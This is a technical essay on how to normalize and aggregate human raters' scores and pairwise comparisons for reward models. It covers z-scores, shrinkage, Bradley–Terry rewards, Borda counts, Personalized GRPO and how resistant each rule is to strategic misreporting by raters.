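A developer can put raters on a common scale if the raters have scored some of the same responses, or if something else connects their scores. Even then, the developer can't tell from the scores whether a rater who gives low marks uses the numbers differently or has a stricter view.

### Three explanations for a low average

Suppose Alice and Bob score responses from 0 to 100, and Alice's average is 40 while Bob's is 60. Alice may give lower numbers for the same opinion, she may have received worse responses, or she may have higher standards. Her average is a sum of all three:

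average score = scoring style + quality of the responses + difference in view

Having both raters score the same responses rules out the second explanation. The scores can't distinguish between the other two, because Alice's scores would all be the same if her style were 5 points harsher and her view of the responses 5 points more favorable.

Giving every rater the same scale doesn't help either. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, point out that one person may stay between 0 and 10 while another stays between 90 and 100. They cite a condition under which averaging across people is valid, which is that everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives them the same two numbers. In translation, showing raters a correct and an incorrect reference might come close to meeting this condition, but in story writing there is no single best answer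 to show. The condition also has the range rule's weakness of assuming that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone.

### Four corrections and what they assume

Suppose Alice's scores for four responses are 20, 30, 40 and 70, and the average across all raters is 60.

| Correction | Alice's scores become | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract her mean | −20, −10, 0, 30 | Raters' true opinions of their responses have the same average |
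| Standardize her scores (z-scores) | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 | Those opinions also have the same spread |
| Ranks | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Equal ranks mean equal quality, and the sizes of gaps can be ignored |
| Shrinkage, halfway | 30, 40, 50, 80 | Raters' styles vary around a common average, and part of Alice's deviation is chance |

Z-scores only shift and stretch a scale, so they can't correct for a rater who sees the step from 1 to 2 as larger than the step from 2 to 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give this as a reason not to rely on them. Ranks are unaffected by such distortions but discard the sizes of the gaps, so an average of ranks can't represent preferences among gambles the way an average of utilities can. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also object that z-scoring may fail because ratings may not be normally distributed. That matters less if raters differ only by a shift and a stretch, since z-scores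 then work for any distribution, as long as the raters' underlying opinions have the same mean and spread.

Shrinkage deals with a different problem, which is that a correction based on a few ratings is mostly noise. It blends the rater's own estimate with the group's:

estimate used = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × group average, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true styles across raters, and V is the variance of the error in this rater's estimate. Suppose styles have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the random error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 20. If Alice has given four ratings, V is 400/4 = 100, so ω is 0.5. Her average is 20 points below the group's, so the shrunken estimate is that she is 10 points too harsh, and 10 is added to each of her scores. With 36 ratings, ω would be 0.9.

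### Translation judges who saw different systems

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have converted each annotator's scores to z-scores for more than a decade. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) still does this, then averages the z-scores for each translation system. In its text-only experiment, two systems would have ranked higher on raw scores.

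The procedure can fail badly when annotators score different systems. Suppose Alice scores only the outputs of systems A and B, Bob scores only those of C and D, and both report the true quality exactly.

| System | True quality | Annotator | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Alice | 1 |
| B | 80 | Alice | −1 |
| C | 60 | Bob | 1 |
| D | 50 | Bob | −1 |

C now ties with A and beats B, although B is 20 points better. If Bob also scores a terrible system at 0, his mean falls, and D's z-score rises from −1 to 0.51. D then beats B as well, although Bob's opinion of D hasn't changed.

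Real evaluations can have a similar problem. In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) ran simulations based on data from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and found that including a very good or very bad system could change how the others ranked. She argues that the competition's way of collecting judgments no longer fit the statistical assumptions it started with.

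Choosing which rater scores which items can help more than correcting the scores afterwards. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors that a formula converted into scores. From these they simulated many evaluations and measured how often a repeat would preserve the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly the first time. They strongly recommend that the same rater score all systems' translations of a given text, so that a harsh rater lowers every system's score for that text. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores helped most in designs they advise against. However, their measure tests only whether rankings are repeatable, so a method that consistently makes the same mistake can still do well on it.

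Riley and colleagues also tested a correction that gives more influence to raters who mark more errors, on the theory that experts rarely mark false errors but often miss real ones. Z-scores instead remove the extra influence of a rater who marks many errors. The two corrections start from the same marks and differ only in whether they treat a long list of errors as thoroughness or severity.

A rater may not always use a scale the same way. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* examines segments that several WMT annotators all scored from 0 to 100, and reports that small interface features can influence how annotators behave. A correction estimated with one interface may therefore be wrong for another.

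### When everyone agrees and normalization still fails

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who agree completely but use different scales and score different items. It calls a rule *sparsely unanimous* if the rule recovers the shared preferences, up to a shift and a stretch, once enough raters have scored each item. In the paper's example, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the raters score the first three items and subtract 1 from each true score. The other half score the last three, doubling each true score and adding 2.

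| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First half of raters | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Second half of raters | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First half, z-scores | −1.07 | −0.27 | 1.34 | – |
| Second half, z-scores | – | −1.34 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| Average z-score | −1.07 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

The average z-scores put the items in the right order but get the distances wrong. The true gap between items 2 and 3 is twice the gap between items 1 and 2, but it becomes six times that gap with z-scores and four times with range normalization. More raters wouldn't help, because each would repeat one of the same two patterns.

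The two items that everyone scored contain the missing information. The gap between items 2 and 3 is 2 for the first half and 4 for the second half, so the second half's numbers are stretched by a factor of two. Halving them gives 0, 2 and 3. The first half gave the shared items −2 and 0, so we then subtract 2 to match them, which leaves −2, 0 and 1. The combined scores are −3, −2, 0 and 1, which are the true scores minus 1.

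Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule can succeed if it normalizes each rater's scores without using anyone else's. "Reasonable" means, among other things, that the normalization is unaffected by shifting or stretching a rater's scores, treats all items alike, and doesn't jump when a score changes slightly. An item's final score must also depend only on the normalized scores for that item. Either z-scores or range normalization, followed by a mean or median, meets all the conditions and therefore fails.

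The proof uses a long list of items whose true scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every rater scores items 1 and 2 and one other. Item 10 gets a z-score of 1.407 from a rater who scores items 1, 2 and 10, and item 100 gets 1.414 from a rater who scores items 1, 2 and 100. Range normalization gives both items exactly 1, because each is the best item its raters saw. As the list grows, the correlation between the final scores and the true ones falls to zero.

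Rescaling each rater's scores so that items 1 and 2 are one unit apart would recover the whole list, but only because these imaginary raters make no errors. If a rater scored item 2 at 2.5 instead of 2, the same rescaling would put item 100 at 67. Real raters need to share more than two items, and the shared items should differ a lot in quality. In simulations by Allouah and colleagues, their algorithm, which relies on shared items, recovered the true scores when raters scored enough items, but did worse than range normalization followed by a median when they scored very few.

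### A reward model as the missing link

Raters who have no responses in common can still be compared through a reward model that scores all the responses. In *PEBS*, Raj fits a slope and an offset for each rater to convert the reward model's scores into that rater's, then shrinks both towards the average across raters. This method doesn't need overlap, but it assumes that the reward model is equally accurate for every rater's responses.

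Raj tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. The table shows the typical error in predicting the held-out scores of 1,394 raters on a 100-point scale.

| Slope and offset | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| One pair for everyone | 25.5 |
| Each rater's own, without shrinkage | 23.7 |
| Each rater's own, with shrinkage | 23.3 |

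Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one pair for everyone. Most of this came from the offset, which reduced the error by 7.46% on its own and helps even if the reward model's scores are shuffled at random. PEBS therefore mainly corrects for how high each rater's scores usually are. The gain was still 7.55% when Raj fitted the corrections to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, so the differences between raters last over time.

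Better predictions don't show that raters differ only in how they use the scale. If Alice's scores are 20 points lower because she dislikes chatbots' manner, an offset of −20 predicts her next score as well as it would if she just gave high scores sparingly. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in raters' values. If that is right, a developer who divides by those slopes to put everyone on one scale removes differences in how much people care.

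PEBS also leaves the order of responses unchanged as long as a rater's slope is positive. Its accuracy at predicting which of two responses a rater prefers was 68.34% with or without individual corrections. For raters with only about three ratings, predictions were worse with shrinkage than with the common pair, so Raj advises waiting until a rater has at least five ratings.

Even with more data, shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It pulls raters with few ratings most strongly towards the average, so if members of a minority group contribute fewer ratings and hold unusual views, it will underestimate how unusual those views are. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when rare but genuine extremes matter.

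### Are permissive raters careless, lenient or right?

Raters may differ in how consistently they apply their standards as well as in their average scores, and rescaling each rater's scores by a fixed slope and offset cannot correct inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that some raters contradict themselves badly. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

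To measure annotators' inconsistency in PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance they would expect if they drew the same number of that annotator's ratings at random. Shifting or stretching the annotator's scale doesn't change this ratio.

On a 100-point scale, annotators with above-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.19 points less harmful on average than the others. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones reversed it on 11.

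Subtracting each annotator's mean would erase the 13-point difference. Whether it should depends on why the difference exists.

| Why inconsistent annotators give lower harm ratings | What to do |
|---|---|
| They use lower numbers for the same judgment | Subtract the mean |
| They think fewer prompts are harmful | Keep the difference |
| They often answer carelessly | Give their ratings less weight |

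Careless answers can look like permissiveness. If attentive annotators average 70 and another annotator rates a third of the prompts at random, that annotator's average will be about 63, because random answers average 50. Ghafouri and colleagues worry mostly about ratings that don't reflect a real opinion, and argue that treating all annotators as interchangeable gives unstable judgments too much weight.

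But their ratio can also make careful annotators look inconsistent. Someone who rates a question about preventing self-harm at 10 and a request for methods at 90 has high variance within the self-harm theme, while someone who rates both at 80 has none. The first annotator is more permissive on average and may be paying more attention to context. Removing such people would make the data stricter by discarding a distinction a model should learn. A better test would be to have annotators rate exact repeats of the same prompt, because differences in content couldn't explain any change in their ratings.

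Developers can't easily avoid these problems by applying one correction to everyone in a demographic group, because annotators' characteristics explained little of their inconsistency in PluriHarms and PRISM. Raj tested six characteristics on PRISM and found that only gender was reliably related to a rater's offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

### Normalizing by preference group

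Some developers want a model to serve different tastes, which means keeping the differences between raters. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, propose a version of GRPO for this purpose. The researchers, all at Apple, sort users into preference groups and keep a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the rewards that responses for each group have earned so far. The advantage is

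(reward − μ of the user's group) / σ of the user's group

Unlike GRPO, this method uses the same divisor for every prompt in a group, so differences in spread between those prompts remain. It is a broad rule, in the sense used earlier, whose scale changes during training.

The main experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The model saw a user's age group, gender, occupation and viewing history, and had to pick the film the user watched next from four candidates. The researchers formed ten groups from the demographic details. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Personalized GRPO chose the right film 65.77% of the time, compared with 63.79% for GRPO. A second comparison in the paper, for the same model and dataset, gives higher figures and a larger difference:

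| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap between best- and worst-served groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9 | 12.5 |
| Personalized GRPO, everyone in one group | 73.0 | 10.1 |
| Personalized GRPO, random groups | 72.0 | 18.4 |
| Personalized GRPO, ten demographic groups | 75.7 | 11.3 |

Real groups did better than random ones, which suggests that the grouping matters. Accuracy peaked at 76.1% with 25 groups and fell to 74.1% with 50, perhaps because some groups then had too little data.

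The evidence that the method treats groups more equally is much weaker. Wang and colleagues say that random labels reduce their method to a single running average, so the two middle rows should be about the same. But they differ by 1.0 point in accuracy and by 8.3 points in the gap between groups, so a fall in the gap from 12.5 to 11.3 could easily be due to chance. The accuracy gain over GRPO is statistically significant across test questions, but that test doesn't account for variation between training runs.

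The experiment also doesn't test whether the method can reconcile raters who use a scale differently. Every user's reward followed the same formula, with 1 for the right film and 0.1 for correct formatting. The groups differed in which films they watched and perhaps in how predictable they were.

On writing tasks, two other language models compared the outputs of Personalized GRPO and GRPO. For descriptions of the next song a user would play, they preferred Personalized GRPO's output 50.1% to 56.0% of the time, depending on the judge and its instructions. For book reviews, they preferred it 67.3% to 75.0% of the time. The "preference groups" in the book task were the star ratings of the reviews, so a person who liked one book and hated another would belong to two groups.

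### An imbalance that standardizing leaves in place

Wang and colleagues explain the need for their method with an example in which a response earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Three preference groups have pass rates p of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. By the formula from *Harder Is Better*, the average absolute GRPO advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), which gives 0.6 for the first and last groups and 1.0 for the middle one. Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO suppresses groups with extreme pass rates, and that using each group's own mean and standard deviation corrects this.

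It can't do so in this example because both methods give identical advantages. The group's mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), the same numbers GRPO used.

| Pass rate | Average size, mean subtracted only | Average size, GRPO | Average size, Personalized GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Standardizing gives every group a variance of 1, but it doesn't equalize the average size of the advantages. Dividing by the mean absolute deviation, 2p(1 − p), would equalize it, but the variance would then be 2.8 for the extreme groups and 1 for the middle one. The table also shows that GRPO's division reduces the imbalance in size rather than creating it. The extreme groups' advantages are 60% as large as the middle group's with the division, and would be 36% as large without it.

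The two methods do differ when prompts within a preference group have different pass rates. Suppose the model always passes half of a group's prompts and always fails the other half, so the group's pass rate is 0.5. GRPO gives every response an advantage of 0. Personalized GRPO gives an advantage of 1 to every response on the prompts the model passes and −1 to every response on the prompts it fails, so the average size of the advantages is 1. But the model can't make all responses to a prompt more likely at once, so these updates cancel out on average and add only noise. A group with a larger average advantage therefore doesn't necessarily have more influence on what the model learns.

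In the film experiment, the divisors probably differed little between groups. If one group's accuracy is 70% and another's is 81%, their standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.39, so dividing by them changes the groups' relative weight by less than a fifth. That alone seems unlikely to explain the 2.7-point gain from using ten groups instead of one.

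## How does training on pairwise comparisons weigh the raters?

A rater who only picks the better of two responses can't score harshly or generously. But the reward model still turns those choices into numbers, and how it does this affects how much each rater counts.

### A unit made of consistency

The usual conversion is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives every response y a reward r(y) and assumes that

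probability of choosing y over y′ = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If y wins a share p of its comparisons with y′, the reward gap that fits this exactly is log(p / (1 − p)):

| Share of comparisons won | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the zero point is still arbitrary, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

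Bradley–Terry rewards have a definite unit, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities lack, because doubling the rewards changes the predicted choices. A 75% chance of choosing one response over another would become 90%. But the unit measures how consistently a rater chooses. Suppose a rater with utility u chooses y over y′ with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))), where a larger η means steadier choices. The fitted reward is then η × u, so a rater with strong preferences and erratic choices can get the same rewards as one with mild preferences and steady choices.

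### Adding models fitted rater by rater

One way to handle disagreement is to fit a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons and then combine the models, as Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose. Suppose a developer combines them by adding. Alice picks response P over Q 95% of the time, and Bob picks Q over P 70% of the time. Their reward gaps are

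Alice: log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 in favour of P
Bob: log(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85 in favour of Q

P wins, and would still win if there were three raters like Bob. Alice may care more about the difference than Bob does, or she may have paid closer attention or followed a rule that is easy to apply without mistakes, such as picking the shorter response.

If Alice picked P every time, a larger reward gap would always fit her choices better. A penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards keeps the gap finite but makes its size depend on λ. The gap is 2.1 if λ is 0.1 and 3.9 if λ is 0.01, so changing a setting meant to stabilize the fit can nearly double her weight.

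The developer could divide each rater's rewards by their standard deviation. That would cancel the effect of consistency, but it would also bring back the assumption that everyone's preferences have the same spread.

### Counting just noticeable differences

Economists proposed a unit of this kind long before language models existed. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that just perceivable increments of pleasure "are equateable" between people. In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz suggested counting how many levels of preference each person can distinguish, and treating each step between levels as equally important for everyone.

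*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) gives a modern version, starting from an example by Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in coffee, so a drinker is indifferent between any number of grains and one more, yet still prefers a sweetened cup to an unsweetened one. In Luce's model, a person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) exceeds a threshold δ, the *just noticeable difference*.

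Argenziano and Gilboa then add an axiom they call Consistency. If only one person's consumption changes, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does. Suppose Alice's utility rises by exactly her threshold. Any further rise would make her prefer the change, so it must make society prefer it too, whatever other people have. One threshold's worth of utility for anyone therefore moves social utility by the same amount, δ₀. For outcomes that are whole numbers of thresholds apart, adding up these steps gives

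social utility = constant + Σ (δ₀ / δᵢ) × uᵢ

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had reached the same rule in 1975 from a different axiom, that society should prefer an outcome if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. Ng calls the rule unweighted utilitarianism, while Argenziano and Gilboa call it weighted. Ng explains that the two names describe the same rule, because the weights become equal once we measure everyone's utility in just noticeable differences.

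Psychologists usually define a just noticeable difference as one that people detect 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% choice rate corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10 for every rater. So a developer who fits a reward function to each rater separately and adds the rewards is following Edgeworth's rule, which counts one just noticeable difference equally for everyone.

The rule sometimes gives sensible answers. Argenziano and Gilboa argue that a disabled driver deserves the nearer parking space partly because that driver notices every extra hundred metres. But they also describe a wine connoisseur who can distinguish many grades between two bottles that taste much the same to a layperson. The rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle, which seems unfair. They reply that taste develops with experience, so it may be worth giving the layperson good wine now to produce more noticeable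 differences later. This reply doesn't apply to someone who will never learn to tell the wines apart.

The problem is more serious in model training. A patient who can't tell which of two answers about a drug dose is correct may choose almost at random, while an editor may reliably pick the one with better punctuation. The fitted rewards then give the editor's preference far more weight, although the patient has more to lose.

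Ng also notes that the consistency axiom assumes one person's consumption can change while everyone else's stays the same, and that people care only about their own. Raters who train a single shared model all get the same responses, so one rater's consumption can't change alone. Ng's revised axiom covers shared goods by holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their consumption, but the comparison then needs information beyond people's choices.

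### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Training usually pools everyone's comparisons and does not give the reward model the rater's identity as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity *hidden context* because it still affects the choices. They prove that a reward model trained this way ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a rater prefers a response to another drawn at random. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

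The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, no small change in r(y) can improve the fit. Leaving out any penalty on large rewards, this requires

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the actual probability that y beats z

where z runs over all the responses and y counts as winning half the time against itself. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

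Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile rank across raters. Pooling therefore normalizes each rater's utilities by replacing them with ranks. If no rater has ties, every rater's ranks are the same numbers in a different order, so their spread is equal by all six of the philosophers' and economists' measures described earlier.

In their main example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who mostly have high incomes. The question is whether the assistant should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The example includes no utilities, so the figures below are illustrative.

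| Students | Share | Gain from hearing about the grant |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | −1 |
| Low-income | 20% | 20 |
| Average | | 3.2 |

If all students choose without error, the response that mentions the grant wins 20% of its comparisons with one that doesn't. Its reward is lower by log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so training teaches the assistant to leave the grant out.

The gap would be 1.39 whether the low-income students gained 2,000 or 2. If they gained 2, the average gain would be −0.4, and leaving the grant out would be right by that measure. The same comparisons can thus come from populations with opposite average preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such data can always rank responses by average utility.

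Inconsistent choices can supply some of the missing information. If high-income students choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 1, they pick the grant response 27% of the time, and its overall share rises to 42%. If their gap is only 0.2, they pick it 45% of the time, and it wins with an overall share of 56%.

*The Sign Estimator* calculates how heavily pooling discounts strong preferences when utilities are linear in the features of responses and the differences between compared responses are normally distributed. The pooled fit weights each person's utilities by how variable that person's choices are, so more consistent raters get less weight. Under the paper's formula, this weight shrinks only in proportion to the growth in utilities, so a person's influence on the fit levels off as their preferences get stronger. This is milder than the paper's conclusion that the people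 who care most are ignored in the limit. A person whose utility gaps have a standard deviation of 10 pulls the fit about 1.9 times as hard as someone with a standard deviation of 1, and the ratio is still about 1.9 at a standard deviation of 100.

Whether this ceiling is a defect depends on who has the strong preferences. It hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

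### The comparisons a developer happens to collect

A response's Borda count depends on its competitors. Suppose the response without the grant describes private tutors, and the developer adds generic replies about application deadlines. High-income students rank the tutors first, the grant second and the generic replies last. Low-income students rank the grant first, the generic replies second and the tutors last.

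| Generic replies | Average win rate, grant | Average win rate, tutors | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | Tutors |
| 2 | 73% | 80% | Tutors |
| 4 | 84% | 80% | Grant |
| 8 | 91% | 80% | Grant |

No student has changed their mind about the grant or the tutors. But the low-income students rank the generic replies between those two responses, so each generic reply makes their preference look stronger.

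The added replies could be paraphrases of one another. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so their number may reflect how the developer sampled them more than what people want. They describe a correction that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the set. Near-copies then split their weight, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness.

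Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives a reason to keep some of this dependence. Arrow's independence condition makes a voting rule insensitive to how strongly people feel, so Maskin proposes a weaker condition. In the example, the generic replies do provide real information, since low-income students put the tutors below even a generic reply, but eight paraphrases provide no more information than one.

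Some developers replace the judgments on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. The tutors response then wins no matter how many generic replies there are, because 80% of students prefer it to each alternative. Using the majority's verdict removes the effect of paraphrases here, but also the only sign that the low-income students have a strong preference.

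The frequency of each pair matters too. Pukdee and colleagues show that if no set of rewards fits all the choices, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to them, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. They also prove that the model fits perfectly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. The reward is then

r(y) = log(probability of y among preferred responses / probability of y among rejected responses)

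A developer can create such data by pairing answers from a good generator with answers from a bad one. The size of a reward gap then depends on how the two generators differ, not on how strongly any rater prefers one answer to the other. So a good fit is not evidence that the rewards measure how much people care.

### Borda for theories that only rank

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord defend the Borda count for some cases of uncertainty between moral theories. They think some theories rank options without measuring the gaps between them. On Kant's theory, for example, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it may make no sense to ask which gap is larger.

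In one of their cases, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot after an acquittal. The judge divides her credence among three theories:

| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| Common-sense | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Deontological | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Following the most probable theory means convicting. The Borda count instead gives each option one point for every option a theory ranks below it, weighted by the credence in that theory. A retrial gets 1.34, an acquittal 0.96 and a conviction 0.70, so the Borda count picks the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

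A rule that picks whichever option wins every head-to-head contest would also choose the retrial. The book rejects all such rules because, when new evidence raises one's credence in a theory, they can switch to an option that theory ranks lower. The Borda count avoids this problem. Among rules that score options by their position in each ranking, it is also the only one that ties all the options whenever the two options in every pair have equal credence in their favor.

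That last condition is open to doubt. If two equally probable theories rank three options in opposite orders, someone might prefer the middle option as a safe compromise. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that their default rule for theories with measurable gaps between options is neutral about risk, so the rule for rankings should be too.

Their argument gives little support to pooling raters' comparisons. They use the Borda count only when a theory provides just a ranking, and reject it for theories that also specify how large the gaps are. The low-income students' gain from hearing about the grant does have a size, but the comparisons didn't record it. Raters can also sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings under the Borda count, a problem that doesn't arise with theories.

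### Aiming at average utility

*The Sign Estimator* proposes a loss function meant to recover average preferences from pooled comparisons. The standard loss fits the reward model to how often raters choose each option. The new loss counts only how many choices the model predicts correctly, so the best prediction for each pair is the majority's choice.

This works if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who values a response more than average, someone else values it less by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility. In the student-aid example, the gains aren't symmetric. The average gain is 3.2, but 80% of students are 4.2 below it and 20% are 16.8 above it. The sign estimator would therefore leave out the grant, as standard training does.

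The paper tested the method on simulated people modelled on real users, without requiring their utilities to be symmetric. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's preferences fell from 12% to 8%. These gains are useful, but the choices were simulated. The guaranteed upper bound on the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

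Halpern and colleagues report limits on what any method can achieve without such an assumption. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η again measures how consistently people choose. For large η, the best response's average utility can, in the worst case, be at least about η times the Borda winner's. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a ratio much below η/2. The bounds grow with η because more consistent choices reveal less about the strength of a preference.

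If a developer records which comparisons came from the same rater, two comparisons per rater are enough, under some conditions, to identify the mix of preferences in the population. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is.

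## Which schemes limit the influence of one extreme scorer?

Normalizing scores stops a rater from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, but the rater can still gain influence by lying about how far apart the options are. Taking a median instead of an average limits both tactics, but it also makes the result less sensitive to sincere strong preferences.

A rater can gain influence by multiplying all their scores by a constant, exaggerating one gap, or changing how they rank the options. Anyone who controls the list of options can also gain influence by adding options that change the range or standard deviation used for normalizing.

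### Five raters and one lie

Suppose five raters score responses A, B and C. Three of them each give 6, 7 and 5. The other two think the responses deserve 7, 6.8 and 0, but they report 7, 0 and 0 because they want A to win.

| Rule | A, honest | B, honest | A, after the lie | B, after the lie | Winner after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | 6.40 | 6.92 | 6.40 | 4.20 | A |
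| Mean of range-normalized scores | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Mean of z-scores | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.45 | A |
| Borda count, in points | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Median of raw scores | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | B |
| Median of z-scores | 0 | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | B |

B wins under every rule if everyone is honest, and C never wins. With the lie, A wins under all three averages. The philosophers' other divisors protect no better, since A also wins under three of them and ties with B under the maximum-to-mean rule.

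Z-scores fail here because standardizing fixes only the total spread of a rater's scores, so the rater can still widen one gap by narrowing another. When the two raters are honest, their z-scores for A and B differ by 0.06, and those for B and C differ by 2.09. When they lie, the gaps become 2.12 and 0. They no longer score C below B, but this doesn't hurt them because the other three raters already rank C last. Reporting 7, 0 and 3.5 for A, B and C would increase A's lead further, from 0.11 to 0.24.

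The size of a gap doesn't affect the Borda count. The two raters report B and C as equal, which gives each option half a point per rater and produces the tie. If they instead rank B last, A wins 7 to 6.

The medians don't change, because B's raw scores are now 7, 7, 7, 0 and 0, and the middle one is still 7. If three of the five raters had told the same lie, B's median would have been 0. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) mentions that judged competitions sometimes compromise by dropping the one or two highest and lowest grades before averaging. Dropping one from each end isn't enough here, since A then gets 6.33 and B gets 4.67. Dropping two from each end leaves only the median.

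### Which tactics work under which rule

If the scale has no upper limit, the two raters can make A win under the raw mean without changing the ratios between their scores. Multiplying their honest scores by ten gives 70, 68 and 0, and A's mean is then 31.6 to B's 31.4. Range normalization and z-scores completely remove the effect of this multiplication.

Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, points out that a voter who wants the most impact will give their favorite candidate the highest allowed score and their least favorite the lowest. Range normalization rescales every ballot this way, so sincere voters no longer lose influence by using the middle of the scale.

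But the result then depends on which candidates are listed, as in the earlier example with response F. In Menton's example, 15 voters in three groups score three candidates from 0 to 2:

| Candidate | Score from each of 7 voters | Score from each of 4 voters | Score from each of the last 4 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Candidate a wins with 14 points to b's 12 and c's 8. If c withdraws, normalization raises the last group's score for b from 1 to 2, and b wins by 16 to 14. Someone who wants a to win therefore has a reason to put c on the ballot. With raw sums, a wins whether or not c runs.

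Menton still considers normalization an improvement because it makes many kinds of interference NP-hard to plan, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. This offers little protection when a developer compares eight responses, since a computer can check all 255 possible shortlists instantly. Raw sums are safer in one respect, because adding candidates can never turn a losing candidate into the winner.

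The table shows how far one rater, or whoever writes the list, can move the result with each tactic.

| Rule | Multiply all scores | Exaggerate one gap | Change the order | Add options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | No limit | No limit | No limit | No effect |
| Mean of range-normalized scores | No effect | Limited | Limited | Can change the winner |
| Mean of z-scores | No effect | Limited | Limited | Can change the winner |
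| Borda count | No effect | No effect | Limited | Can change the winner |
| Median of raw scores | To the next score | To the next score | To the next score | No effect |
| Median of z-scores | No effect | To the next score | To the next score | Can change the winner |

"To the next score" means one rater can move an option's median no further than the neighbouring score that someone else reported. "No effect" in the last column means the new option doesn't change how the old ones compare, although the new option could still win.

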